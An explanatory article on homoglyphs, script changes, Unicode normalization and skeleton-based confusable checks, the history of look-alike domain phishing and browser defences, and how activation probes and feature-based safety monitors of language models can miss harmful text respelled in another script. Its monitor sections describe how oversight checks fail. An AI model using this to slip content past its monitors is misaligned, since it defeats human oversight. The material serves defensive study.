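# Homoglyphs, changes of script and safety monitors that read a model's internal features

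## What are homoglyphs, scripts and feature-based monitors?

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another character but that a computer treats as a different one. For example, the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look the same in most typefaces, but a program that compares text treats them as different letters, just as it does a and q. Fraudsters have used homoglyphs to register web addresses that look like those of well-known companies. Di Cristofaro (2025) notes in *Data interference* that homoglyphs also disrupt software that translates text or detects hate speech.

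Text can also change alphabet with no trick involved. Serbian has two, Latin and Cyrillic, and its speakers use both in everyday life.

Either kind of change may cause trouble for developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini. Some developers now look for misuse with monitors that use the numbers a model computes internally as well as the text a user typed. These monitors may still fail when the same content is written in different characters. The terms used here come from typography, text encoding and machine learning, and their meanings can vary between fields. For example, corpus linguists call each occurrence of a word in a text a "token", while people who build language models often use the term for a fragment of a word.

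### Characters, glyphs, code points and scripts

Nearly all modern software stores text using a standard called Unicode. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the standard's chapter on design principles, distinguishes characters from glyphs. A character is the smallest abstract unit of writing that carries meaning. A glyph is the shape a font gives a character on a screen or in print. One character may have several glyphs. The Cyrillic letter п, for example, has different italic forms in Russia and Serbia.

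Unicode gives each character a number, called its code point. Code points range from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal (base sixteen), according to the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms*. That is a little over 1.1 million values, many of them still unassigned. Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а is U+0430. To store or send these numbers, a computer turns them into bytes, usually with a scheme called UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. Di Cristofaro cites a count in which 98.3% of websites used UTF-8 in July 2024. In UTF-8, Latin a is the single byte 61 in hexadecimal, and Cyrillic а is the two bytes D0 B0.

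A script is a collection of letters and signs used by one or more writing systems. Scripts and languages do not correspond one to one. Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian each use a different subset of the Cyrillic script, as the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) explains; Japanese uses four scripts at once, and Turkish switched from the Arabic script to the Latin script.

Homoglyphs exist because Unicode gives letters from different scripts separate code points even when they look the same. Within a script it merges duplicates, so the a of French and the a of Serbian Latin share one code point. One practical reason for keeping scripts separate is that software needs to convert between cases. The capitals B (Latin) and В (Cyrillic) look identical, but their lowercase forms are b and в, so software could not convert between cases if the capitals shared a code point. Some letters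 look alike across scripts because scripts descend from common ancestors and borrow from one another, and because simple shapes such as a stroke or circle are easy to invent independently.

The Unicode Consortium calls characters that look similar or identical "confusable". They need not come from different scripts. The digit 1 and the lowercase letter l, for example, look nearly identical in many fonts.

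### Four things that are easy to confuse

Homoglyph substitution replaces a character with one that looks the same. Transliteration writes the same words of the same language in another script, and transliteration into the Latin script is called romanization. Translation moves the content into another language, which changes the words. Mixed-script text is any text that contains characters from two or more scripts, whatever the reason.

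| | Harmless example | Appearance | Code points | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph substitution | English "map" with a Cyrillic а | Same | Different | Same |
| Transliteration | Serbian "voda" becomes "вода" | Different | Different | Same |
| Translation | English "water" becomes Serbian "voda" | Different | Different | Different |
| Mixed-script text | A Russian sentence that contains "Wi-Fi" | Visibly mixed here, though not always | From two or more scripts | Any |

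The altered "map" is both a homoglyph substitution and mixed-script text, because a Cyrillic letter sits between two Latin ones. Software can therefore treat mixed scripts within a word as a warning sign. Mixed scripts across a whole text are a weak sign, because ordinary Japanese mixes scripts in nearly every sentence, and a Russian message about a wireless router mixes Cyrillic and Latin.

In Serbian, "voda" in Latin script and "вода" in Cyrillic both mean water and are pronounced the same. The letters o and a look alike in the two scripts, but v/в and d/д do not, so nobody would mistake one spelling for the other. Serbian is unusual in that a fixed mapping converts text from one script to the other and back with nothing lost, which is why *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) uses it as a test case. Informal romanization of Arabic or Greek is much less consistent, and two people may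 well spell the same word differently.

Translation matters here mainly as a confounder. If a monitor works on English but fails on Serbian written in Cyrillic, either the change of language or the change of script could be the cause. The two can be separated by comparing Serbian "voda" with "вода", which changes only the script, and "water" with "voda", which changes the language but keeps the Latin script.

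### From letters to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. Developers build the list from a large sample of text so that frequent strings get their own entries. The tokenizer splits rare strings into several shorter pieces, down to single characters or even single bytes.

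"Map" in Latin letters is a common English word and will usually be one token. With a Cyrillic а in the middle, it matches no single token, and the tokenizer is likely to split it into m, а and p. "Voda" might be one token or split into vo + da, and "вода" might be one token or split into во + да. The exact splits vary by model. But the Latin and Cyrillic pieces are separate entries in the tokenizer's list, with different numbers, and those numbers don't indicate that the pieces spell the same word. Karne found that the two Serbian scripts share no tokens in the tokenizer of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, though the number of tokens for the same sentence differed by only one or two on average.

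So a person, a filter and a model each receive a different form of the same text. A person reads the altered "map" as "map" and notices nothing. A string filter, which searches for an exact sequence of code points, finds no match. The language model receives three fragments in place of a familiar token, and whether it recovers the word depends on the context and its training data. A Serbian reader recognises "вода" at once, but an English reader probably does not. A filter for "voda" again finds no match, but the model receives tokens that may have appeared many times in its Serbian training data, and in its Russian data too, since the word has the same spelling and meaning in both languages.

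Di Cristofaro showed in a small test that software and people can disagree about how many words a text contains. He added emojis and homoglyphs, or look-alike letters, to a short English sentence about love. A human reader would count eight words in the result, with seven distinct forms. One standard program for analysing collections of text counted nine words, and two others counted thirteen. The emojis and homoglyphs both contributed to the differences, and the test does not separate their effects, but it suggests that a few such additions are enough to change the count.

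### Layers, activations, probes and features

After tokenization, a model passes the text through a stack of layers. The version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) has 62 layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list a token starts with depends only on that token. Each layer then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so in later layers a token's activations can reflect the phrase or sentence so far. Two spellings that share no tokens might therefore still end up with similar activations, but it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

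A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run labelled examples through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit the probe to tell one group of examples from the other. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a layer near the middle of the model. Probes are attractive because they add little computation to what the model already does to reply, whereas using a second language model as a checker could double the computation.

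A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to represent activations using a few entries from a very large dictionary. Unlike a probe, it isn't trained to detect a property that somebody chose in advance. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers often find that a feature responds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 features, at settings where only about 10 to 20 are active at once.

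There are too many features for people to inspect by hand, so a language model usually names them. It receives the passages that activated a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "rivers and drinking water", called the feature label. The label is a guess based only on those passages. If they were all in English, the label would be the same whether or not the feature also responds to "вода".

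A feature-based monitor is a safety check that bases its decision on a model's activations or SAE features, not on the text alone. Whatever its design, it computes a score and compares it with a threshold. A score above the threshold triggers a refusal, a block, or a closer look by a slower, more compute-intensive checker. The amount of text that a score covers varies between monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), or *Monitoring Activations* for short, compares probes whose training labels apply to single tokens, chunks of text, conversation turns or whole session records. Even for the same probe, the error rate per token is a different quantity from the error rate per conversation.

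### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor is meant to flag any message about water, and it flags messages that score above a threshold of 0.5. It scores ten messages. The four about water score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other six score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The monitor flags three of the four water messages and one of the six others. Its miss rate, the share of cases it should flag that it does not, is 1 in 4, or 25%. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags, is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Karne also applies the miss rate to single features, by counting the pairs of feature and sentence in which the feature should be active but is not.

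F1 is a single number that combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the monitor catches). The formula is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), which here gives 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. F1 also depends on how common the true cases are. If there were 600 innocent messages instead of six, the same false positive rate would produce 100 false alarms, and F1 would drop to about 0.06.

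AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The ten messages make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The true case scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24 = 0.875. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

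Now suppose the senders write the same ten messages in another script, and every score shrinks by two fifths. The messages rank in the same order as before, but the threshold remains 0.5, and only one water message, at 0.54, still clears it.

| Measure | Original script | Other script, every score 40% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 25% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
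| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The numbers are invented, but this could happen, which is a reason to be wary of any claim about scripts that rests on AUC alone. If the AUC is unchanged, the scores still rank the messages as well as before, but a monitor with a threshold fixed on English text might catch nothing.

### Represented, detected, acted on

A model may understand a text in an unfamiliar spelling even when a monitor fails to flag the text. Such a failure raises three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

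Researchers can check whether a model still represents the meaning of a respelled sentence by comparing its activations or active features for the two spellings. The miss rate at the monitor's working threshold shows whether the monitor responds to that meaning. A model may represent "вода" well while a probe trained only on English examples gives it a low score. The reply shows whether the model acts on the meaning. A miss by the monitor matters little if the spelling is too garbled for the model to use the request, but it is dangerous if the model answers competently.

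A monitor's score can also mix detecting harm with predicting whether the model will refuse. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) took readings from 15 models at two points, on prompts that they had reworded or framed persuasively. Readings at the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of whether the particular model went on to refuse, while readings just before the reply followed the model's own decision. At the same false-alarm rate, the later readings caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's refusals. But the later readings partly predict refusal, so anything that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score, and the monitor misses harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

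## How have look-alike domain names been used for phishing, and what stopped them?

Homoglyphs were a problem for web browsers long before people used them with chatbots. In phishing, a fraudster imitates a bank, a shop or another trusted organisation to collect passwords or install malicious software. The web address is often the only clue that a page is fake, and a homoglyph can make a fake address look like the real one. Browser makers and domain registries have worked on the problem for more than twenty years, with some success, but every defence has gaps, and several make the web worse for people who don't write in Latin letters.

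### How internationalized domain names work

A domain name such as www.example.com is a series of labels separated by dots. The last label, here com, is the top-level domain. Each top-level domain has a registry, the organisation that keeps the list of names under it. Browsers look names up in the Domain Name System (DNS), which in practice accepts only ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and a few symbols).

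An internationalized domain name (IDN) has other characters in at least one label. Engineers did not rebuild the DNS to accept them. Instead, the browser converts each such label to ASCII, using a scheme called Punycode, and adds the prefix "xn--". Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes xn--bb-eka.at. (Chromium is the open-source project behind the Chrome browser.)

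Punycode copies the label's ASCII characters, then adds a hyphen and a short code for the other characters and their positions. "Map" with a Cyrillic а becomes xn--mp-7kc, where "mp" is the two Latin letters and "7kc" encodes U+0430 and its position between them. "Вода" has no ASCII letters to copy, so it becomes xn--80adg3b.

The DNS therefore treats "map" and its imitation as different names, map and xn--mp-7kc. But the browser usually converts the second name back to Unicode before showing it in the address bar, where the two look the same. Phishers exploit this difference between the name the network uses and the name a person reads.

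A browser could expose non-ASCII look-alikes by always showing domain names in Punycode, and Firefox has long had a hidden setting that does so. But then every Russian, Greek or Hindi name would appear as a string like xn--80adg3b, which people who read those languages could neither recognise nor check. *IDN Display Algorithm*, a page by Firefox's maker Mozilla, calls Punycode "gobbledigook". Browsers therefore need a rule for when to show Punycode, and most of the history of this subject is about that rule.

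### From one foreign letter to a whole foreign word

Security researchers call the trick a homograph attack. To show that it was feasible, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher legally registered a variant of microsoft.com that contained Russian letters, as they reported in *The Homograph Attack* (2002). Few people could have fallen for it then, since most browsers needed extra software to open such a name. They worried most about a fake bank site that passes all traffic on to the real one. Customers would see their real accounts and not notice the fraudster collecting their passwords. They proposed forbidding names that mix alphabets, highlighting foreign letters in colour, or comparing each requested name with registered names that look the same. Browsers later adopted versions of the first and third remedies.

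By early 2005, nearly every browser could open internationalized domain names (IDNs). That February, Eric Johanson demonstrated a link that seemed to lead to PayPal but had one Cyrillic letter in it. His advisory, which Kovacs (2005) posted as *The state of homograph attacks*, listed Firefox, Safari, Opera and OmniWeb as vulnerable. Internet Explorer was unaffected only because it needed a plug-in to open IDNs. Johanson had warned the companies in January. Opera replied that it had implemented IDNs correctly and would not change anything. Apple and Verisign, the company that runs .com, had not replied by the time he published. Mozilla offered a way to switch IDNs off, and a Mozilla developer argued for leaving them off by default until the browser had "proper anti-spoofing measures in place".

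Mozilla's first lasting measure was a list of trusted top-level domains. If a registry applied and Mozilla approved its anti-spoofing policy, Firefox showed every name under that domain in Unicode. This protected people fairly well, but IDNs were unreadable under domains whose registries hadn't applied or hadn't satisfied Mozilla, and hundreds of new top-level domains were on the way. In 2012 Mozilla added a rule for domains outside the list. Firefox would show a label in Unicode if all its letters came from one script, or from one of a few permitted combinations such as Latin with Japanese. Johanson's PayPal link fails this test because it mixes Latin and Cyrillic.

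The developers knew the rule would miss look-alike names that are each written in a single script. A Mozilla design page gives the example of сахар, the Russian word for sugar, which looks just like the meaningless Latin string "caxap". Mozilla accepted the risk on the grounds that nobody had reported trouble with such names and that many registrars refused to sell a look-alike pair to two different owners. It also noted that a browser has only milliseconds to decide and no database of existing names to search.

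In 2017 Xudong Zheng registered a .com name that looked like Apple's but consisted entirely of Cyrillic letters. Zheng found the two names visually indistinguishable in the fonts that Chrome and Firefox used (*Phishing with Unicode Domains*, 2017). Both browsers would have displayed an imitation with only one Cyrillic letter as Punycode. They displayed the all-Cyrillic version as an ordinary address because a check for mixed scripts, however refined, cannot detect a label written entirely in one script.

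Zheng had reported the problem to Google and Mozilla in January, and Google fixed it in Chrome 58. Gervase Markham, Mozilla's policy lead, declined to do the same. His reasons concerned fairness between languages as much as security.

### Phishing campaigns and registered look-alikes

Researchers carried out the demonstrations of 2002, 2005 and 2017, but criminals use look-alike characters too. In August 2025 a researcher known as JAMESWT found a campaign against people who rent out property through Booking.com. According to TechRadar's *Booking.com phishing scam uses secret characters to trick victims*, the emails told them that somebody had complained about their listing and that they would lose the listing unless they reviewed the complaint quickly. The link contained a Japanese character that some fonts draw much like a slash. Red Hot Cyber's *It only took one too many! Phishing scam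 impersonating Booking.com using homoglyphics* (2025) explains that this made the address look like a page on Booking.com's own site, although it led to a fake domain. That site tried to install malware.

Unlike in the earlier cases, the attackers imitated a slash and left the brand's name intact, so readers misjudged where the domain name ended. Everything before the first real slash belongs to the domain name, and the end of that name determines who owns the site. Restricting mixed scripts offers little protection here, because browsers have to allow Latin letters beside Japanese ones for ordinary Japanese names. The victims also saw the link in an email, where a browser's display rules don't apply.

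Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006), in *Cutting through the Confusion*, made one of the first attempts to measure how common look-alike IDNs are. According to *ShamFinder* (2019), they monitored a campus network for visits to look-alike names and queried the DNS for imitations of a limited set of well-known domains. Later researchers started from lists of registered names. *Influences of Human Demographics, Brand Familiarity and Security Backgrounds on Homograph Recognition* (2019) summarises a scan of DNS records that found 1.4 million registered IDNs, of which 1,516 (about one in 900) looked very similar to a reputable brand's domain. Chiba and colleagues later examined an estimated 4.4 million IDNs under 570 top-level domains and identified 8,284 look-alikes (about one in 500), many of them aimed at brands outside the English-speaking world.

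The two shares aren't directly comparable, because each depends on which brands the researchers included and how close a resemblance they required. They also measure registrations rather than frauds. Some companies register look-alikes of their own names to stop others from using them, and a look-alike may even be the correct spelling of a brand's name. Le Pochat and colleagues generated 15,276 IDNs that brands with accents in their names would plausibly want. In 2019, 43% were still available to register.

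Ordinary misspellings appear to be used far more than look-alikes. The same 2019 study of homograph recognition reports earlier work in which typosquatters, people who register likely typing errors, had targeted 95% of the popular domains examined. During Mozilla's 2017 debate about Zheng's finding, one participant said that he had never seen anyone lose anything of value to a name written wholly in look-alikes, and that phishers made enough money without them. His remark is weak evidence, since victims of a perfect imitation may never find out how they were fooled, but it is consistent with the numbers. Look-alike IDNs are a small part of phishing, and they matter mainly because even a careful person can't spot them.

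### What registries can prevent

The registry is in the best position to stop a look-alike, because it has the full list of existing names and time to check new ones against it. It can limit which characters it accepts. The registry for .рф, Russia's Cyrillic top-level domain, takes only Cyrillic names, so nobody can register a name that mixes scripts there. Once somebody owns a name, a registry can also block its look-alikes or bundle them with it, so that they go to the same owner. Under .ca, for instance, only the owner of a name can register accented versions of it.

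In *IDN script mixing policy*, a proposal to Mozilla, the Chromium developer Shin reviewed the rules of Verisign and country registries on mixing scripts. According to the matching change in Chromium, major registries already barred names that combined Latin letters with any other script except Chinese, Japanese and Korean. But Zheng's name used only one script, and the .com registry accepted it.

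Registries also don't control subdomains. Whoever owns example.com can put any label in front of it, and addresses like the Booking.com one depend on this. Blocking variants also favors whoever registers first. Latin names came first in .com, so under a strict rule a Russian sugar merchant could be refused сахар.com because somebody had already bought the meaningless caxap.com.

### When browsers show Punycode

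Chrome decides separately for each label in a domain name whether to display it in Unicode or Punycode. According to the current Chromium document, it first decodes the label and shows Punycode if decoding fails or the label contains a character that Unicode's security rules or Chrome's own list disallow. It then checks the scripts: Latin, Greek and Cyrillic may not appear together, and basic Latin letters may share a label only with Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing. It also rejects labels with mixed number systems, invisible characters or characters in unusual positions.

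After these steps, Chrome runs the check it added in response to Zheng. It shows Punycode if every letter of a label has a look-alike in another script and the top-level domain gives no reason to expect the label's own script. A Cyrillic top-level domain counts as a reason, and so do a few Latin ones, such as .ru and .ua, that host many Cyrillic names. The following examples use harmless words to show the results of the two script checks.

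| Name | Check for mixed scripts | Check for a whole word of look-alikes | Address bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "map" with a Cyrillic а, under .com | Fails | Not needed | Punycode |
| вода.com | Passes | Passes, because в and д don't look like Latin letters | Unicode |
| сахар.com | Passes | Fails | Punycode |
| сахар.рф | Passes | Passes, because the ending is Cyrillic | Unicode |

The third row shows how the check can affect legitimate sites. Сахар.com might well belong to an honest sugar merchant, but Chrome still displays the name in an unreadable form. When Google introduced the check, it affected about 2,800 of roughly a million IDNs under .com, or 0.3%. A Mozilla developer asked how many of the 2,800 were legitimate, and nobody had an answer.

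The figure comes from the long argument in wvsrk1lx's bug report, *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*. Markham objected mainly that Chrome's fix makes Cyrillic a second-class script, because its users can no longer write everything in it that they could before. He wrote that users of Latin would resent the same treatment if the internet had started in Russia and Latin had arrived late. He also pointed out that some registries already give look-alike names to a single owner, and saw no reason to penalise their customers for other registries' laxity. His opponents replied that the registries had clearly failed, that they could do nothing about subdomains, and that the most popular browser already showed the names in question as Punycode.

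Some people in the thread preferred the approach of Microsoft's browsers, which took the user's language settings into account, as Chrome had until version 51. A person who reads no Cyrillic loses nothing when Cyrillic names are shown as Punycode. Markham objected that many people read scripts that aren't listed in their computer's settings, and that a company with a Cyrillic name could never know which of its customers would see it in Cyrillic. Language settings also don't protect people who read Cyrillic, and to them Zheng's name looked just as much like Apple's.

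Mozilla publicly defended its position for some time, telling Krebs on Security (2018) that its limits on mixing scripts had solved "almost all IDN spoofing problems" and that registries were best placed to deal with the rest. But some look-alikes, such as googlé.com, an example in the Chromium document, use only Latin letters, so rules about mixing scripts don't apply to them.

Chrome can catch some of these because it also compares names with likely targets. It strips the accents from a name, reduces each character to a standard look-alike form, and shows Punycode if the result matches a popular domain. A separate check can block the page with a full-screen warning when the name resembles one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the user has recently spent time on. Chrome may also warn visitors away from a legitimate site whose name happens to be similar. The check protects only the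 names it compares against, so a small bank's customers get the warning only if they have used its real site recently.

Firefox has since moved closer to Chrome. It adopted the stricter limits on mixing scripts, according to a later Mozilla bug report. The source code of Firefox 147, in Debian's *nsIDNService.cpp*, also contains a check much like the one Markham rejected. The browser shows Punycode when all the Cyrillic letters in a label look Latin, unless the top-level domain is Cyrillic or belongs to a short list of countries and regions that use the script. A preference turns this check on or off, but there is no such setting for a similar Thai check. Mozilla's page on its display rules still describes words made wholly of look-alikes as permitted.

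Checks of this kind need constant updates. *Two Characters Can Bypass Chromium's Phishing Defenses, Researchers Find* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reported that researchers had found two more characters that Chromium's checks let through.

Browsers can also block known phishing sites, whatever their names look like, using lists such as Google's Safe Browsing. This doesn't burden honest users of other scripts, and it can draw on much more information than a name. But listing a site takes time. The developer of Chrome's fix noted in the Mozilla thread that an attacker could register a domain and use it to target a specific person within hours.

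### Certificates and password managers

Many people learned to look for a padlock in the address bar, which means that the site has a certificate and the connection is encrypted. For an ordinary certificate, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain. The owner of xn--mp-7kc.com can therefore get a genuine certificate, and a user who visits by mistake sees the padlock and no certificate warning, because the connection to the wrong site is encrypted too.

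The security researcher Paul Moore registered a look-alike of Lloyds Bank's address, using only Latin letters, and obtained a certificate that gave it a green padlock (WeLiveSecurity, 2015). The Georgia Straight reported that Zheng's imitation of Apple also had a secure connection. A certificate's details usually show the Punycode form of the name, which helps anyone who opens them, but few people do. A more expensive type of certificate, called extended validation, confirms which organisation runs a site.

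Password managers do much better, without examining glyphs. They store each password with its domain and offer to fill it in only when the domain matches exactly. After Zheng's demonstration, Sophos noted that a password saved for Apple's Latin domain would not match the Cyrillic one. The check works however many foreign letters the imitation contains, even if no browser rule covers their script. It doesn't inconvenience users of legitimate Cyrillic or Thai domains, since those match exactly too. The protection fails if a confused user copies the password across by hand, and it doesn't help when the fake site tries to install malware, as in the Booking.com campaign.

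Exact matching also makes a string filter miss "map" spelled with a Cyrillic а. When a password manager finds no match, it does nothing, so an unfamiliar spelling is harmless, whereas a filter that searches for forbidden words lets the text through. A filter for free text can't simply use the password manager's approach, because nobody can list in advance every sentence people may send. A message also has no top-level domain to suggest which script to expect, and a Serbian message written entirely in Cyrillic is normal.

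## What do Unicode normalization and confusable checks repair?

The Unicode Consortium publishes rules and data for comparing strings more loosely than by exact match. Normalization rewrites character sequences that Unicode treats as equivalent into a single form. Confusable detection compares strings by appearance, and script detection identifies the writing systems in a string. These procedures undo many odd encodings and expose many imitations, but none of them converts text from one script to another.

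### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

Many characters have more than one encoding. The letter é can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain e followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. Unicode has both because it took over ready-made accented letters from older character sets. The two look the same, but a program that compares code points finds two different strings. People who type é rarely know which one their keyboard produced.

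The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (UAX #15, 2026), an annex to the Unicode Standard, defines two relations between such sequences. Canonical equivalence holds between sequences that represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. The two encodings of é are canonically equivalent. So are the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega, because the symbol for ohms is an omega.

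Compatibility equivalence is looser and holds between sequences that represent the same abstract character or characters but may look or behave differently. For example, the full-width ａ, which East Asian typography uses to make a Latin letter as wide as a Chinese character, is compatibility equivalent to an ordinary a. A superscript 9 is likewise equivalent to a plain 9, and the single character ¼ to the sequence 1/4.

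### The four normalization forms

A normalization form is a rule for choosing one sequence of code points from all the equivalent ones. Once a program has converted two strings to the same form, it can check whether they are equivalent by comparing them code point by code point. The four forms are NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD. The K stands for compatibility, because C already stands for composition.

| | Accents kept separate | Accents combined with letters |
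|---|---|---|
| Canonical equivalence only | NFD | NFC |
| Compatibility equivalence too | NFKD | NFKC |

For all four normalization forms, the program first looks up each character's decomposition in Unicode's data and repeats this until nothing is left to decompose. It uses only canonical decompositions for NFD and NFC, and both canonical and compatibility decompositions for NFKD and NFKC. It then sorts the accents on each letter into a fixed order, so a q with a dot above and a dot below comes out the same whichever dot the writer typed first. NFD and NFKD end there. For NFC and NFKC, the program then recombines letters and accents wherever Unicode has a suitable single character.

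The following table runs four inputs through each form. The last column shows the result of the skeleton algorithm, which compares strings by appearance.

| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point (U+00E9) | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| é as e plus accent (U+0065 U+0301) | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 |
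| Full-width ａ (U+FF41) | U+FF41 | U+FF41 | U+0061 | U+0061 | U+0061 |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0061 |

All four Unicode normalization forms make the two versions of é match, but only NFKC and NFKD turn the full-width a into Latin a, U+0061. No form changes the Cyrillic а, so a filter that normalizes its input with NFKC or NFKD will recognise "map" written with a full-width a but miss it when written with a Cyrillic а.

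The Unicode Consortium deliberately keeps Cyrillic а distinct from Latin a under normalization. A full-width ａ is a Latin a in an unusual shape, but Cyrillic а is a different letter from a different alphabet. Resemblance isn't enough for equivalence, nor is it required, as ¼ and 1/4 show. The Consortium couldn't merge the two letters now, because its stability policy guarantees that a string of assigned characters will normalize the same way in every later version. Its *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* asked reviewers to check the normalization data for new characters especially carefully, because nobody can correct that data after release.

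NFC is safe for almost any text. Most text is already in NFC, and the World Wide Web Consortium recommends it for all web content. The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply NFKC blindly, since it can turn 2⁵ into 25. The Consortium likens NFKC to converting text to lowercase, which helps a program find the core meaning but changes the text in ways that aren't always appropriate. A filter can therefore check an NFKC copy of a message while the software keeps the original.

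Software that checks text in pieces also has to normalize again around each join. If one piece ends in e and the next begins with a combining accent, the joined text is not in NFC, even if each piece is.

### How the skeleton algorithm works

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or UTS #39, describes a separate table and algorithm for look-alikes. The table, confusables.txt, maps characters to prototypes. A prototype is a character or short sequence that stands for everything that looks like it. The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a. The prototype of œ is the two-letter sequence oe, and the prototype of Latin m is rn, because r and n side by side resemble an m in many fonts.

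For ordinary left-to-right text, a program computes a string's skeleton in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove every character that Unicode classes as "default ignorable", which mostly means invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character with no entry in the table stays as it is.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, since the replacements may have brought in new accents.

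The confusable check converts each string to a skeleton by replacing certain characters with look-alikes, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. For the Latin word "map", it replaces m with rn and leaves the other letters alone, which gives "rnap". For "map" with a Cyrillic а, it also replaces the Cyrillic letter with a Latin a, which gives "rnap" again, so the two strings are confusable.

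Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and software may store their characters in a different order from the one it displays. The program therefore first rearranges the string into display order and flips characters that have a mirror image, such as brackets. Whether two strings look the same can also depend on the direction of the surrounding paragraph. The Consortium gives an example of two strings of Latin, Greek and Hebrew characters that look the same in a left-to-right paragraph but different in a right-to-left one.

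The Unicode Consortium sorts confusable pairs by script:

| Type of pair | Example | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script | "modem" and "modern" | Both are Latin |
| Mixed-script | "map" and "map" with a Cyrillic а | The strings have no script in common |
| Whole-script | Latin "caxap" and Cyrillic сахар | They have no script in common, and each keeps to one script |

Formally, whole-script pairs are a special case of mixed-script pairs.

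### Invisible characters

The second step of the algorithm matters because a character can change a string without changing how it looks. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, prevents neighbouring letters from joining in scripts such as Arabic. It has no visible effect between the letters of "map", but a filter that searches for m, a and p in a row no longer finds them. NFKC leaves the character in place, whereas the skeleton algorithm deletes it.

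Deleting invisible characters does no harm in a temporary copy made for comparison, but in the text itself it can change the meaning. The same six Persian letters mean "names of" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one after the fourth. In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains an invisible joiner, and the first word has an unacceptable shape without it. The Unicode Consortium excludes both characters from names by default, but suggests that systems meant to support everyday spelling should allow them in the contexts where a script needs them.

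Variation selectors raise a similar problem. These invisible characters set the shape of the character before them, such as whether an emoji appears in colour or black and white. According to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026), a page of release news, researchers have shown that sequences of variation selectors can be used to attack AI applications. Version 18.0 of Unicode, released in September 2026, therefore recommends that software make improper uses of them visible. The skeleton algorithm also removes variation selectors, so its output can't show whether a message contained any. A monitor meant to detect hidden characters has to check for them before cleaning the text.

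### Why skeletons are only for comparison

The skeleton algorithm garbles text. It turns "A modern map" into "A rnodern rnap" and replaces every digit 1 with a lowercase l. Cyrillic text becomes a jumble of scripts, since some letters have Latin prototypes and others don't. The Unicode Consortium states that skeletons are unsuitable for display and that developers should "definitely not" use them to normalize names. Feeding them to a language model would also be a mistake, because the model would receive the non-word "rnap" even when the sender had spelled "map" in the ordinary way.

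Stored skeletons can also go out of date, because the confusables table changes between Unicode versions, unlike the data behind normalization. For Unicode 18.0, the Consortium removed many lines that the algorithm never used, made corrections, and added entries from a large backlog of public contributions. The same string may have different skeletons under different versions of the table, so a system that stores skeletons must recompute them whenever it moves to a new version of Unicode.

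Skeletons are still useful for word filters. A filter computes the skeleton of each word on its list and each word in an incoming message, then looks for matches. It doesn't change the message itself.

Skeletons and NFKC can also give conflicting results. The confusables table maps the long s, ſ, to f because the two look much alike, whereas NFKC converts it to s because it is a form of that letter. "ſun" therefore has the same skeleton as "fun", but NFKC turns it into "sun". The order of the two procedures can affect the result, since a developer who runs NFKC first will miss the match with "fun". The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counted only 31 such conflicts among about 6,565 entries in a version of the table before 18.0.

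### Detecting scripts

A program can also catch an imitation by checking whether a string mixes scripts that don't belong together, which requires no second string for comparison. It lists the scripts and writing systems in which each character can appear, then looks for one that all the characters share. If there is none, the string is mixed-script. For example, "map" with a Cyrillic а is mixed-script because m and p can appear in Latin, but а can appear only in Cyrillic.

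Digits and most punctuation are treated as belonging to every script, so replacing an l with the digit 1 doesn't count as mixing scripts. The same is true of Unicode's mathematical alphabets, so a word in mathematical sans-serif letters matches any script, though NFKC converts it to plain letters. A separate check looks for digits from more than one number system in a string. It would flag a Bengali four, which looks like an 8, among ordinary digits.

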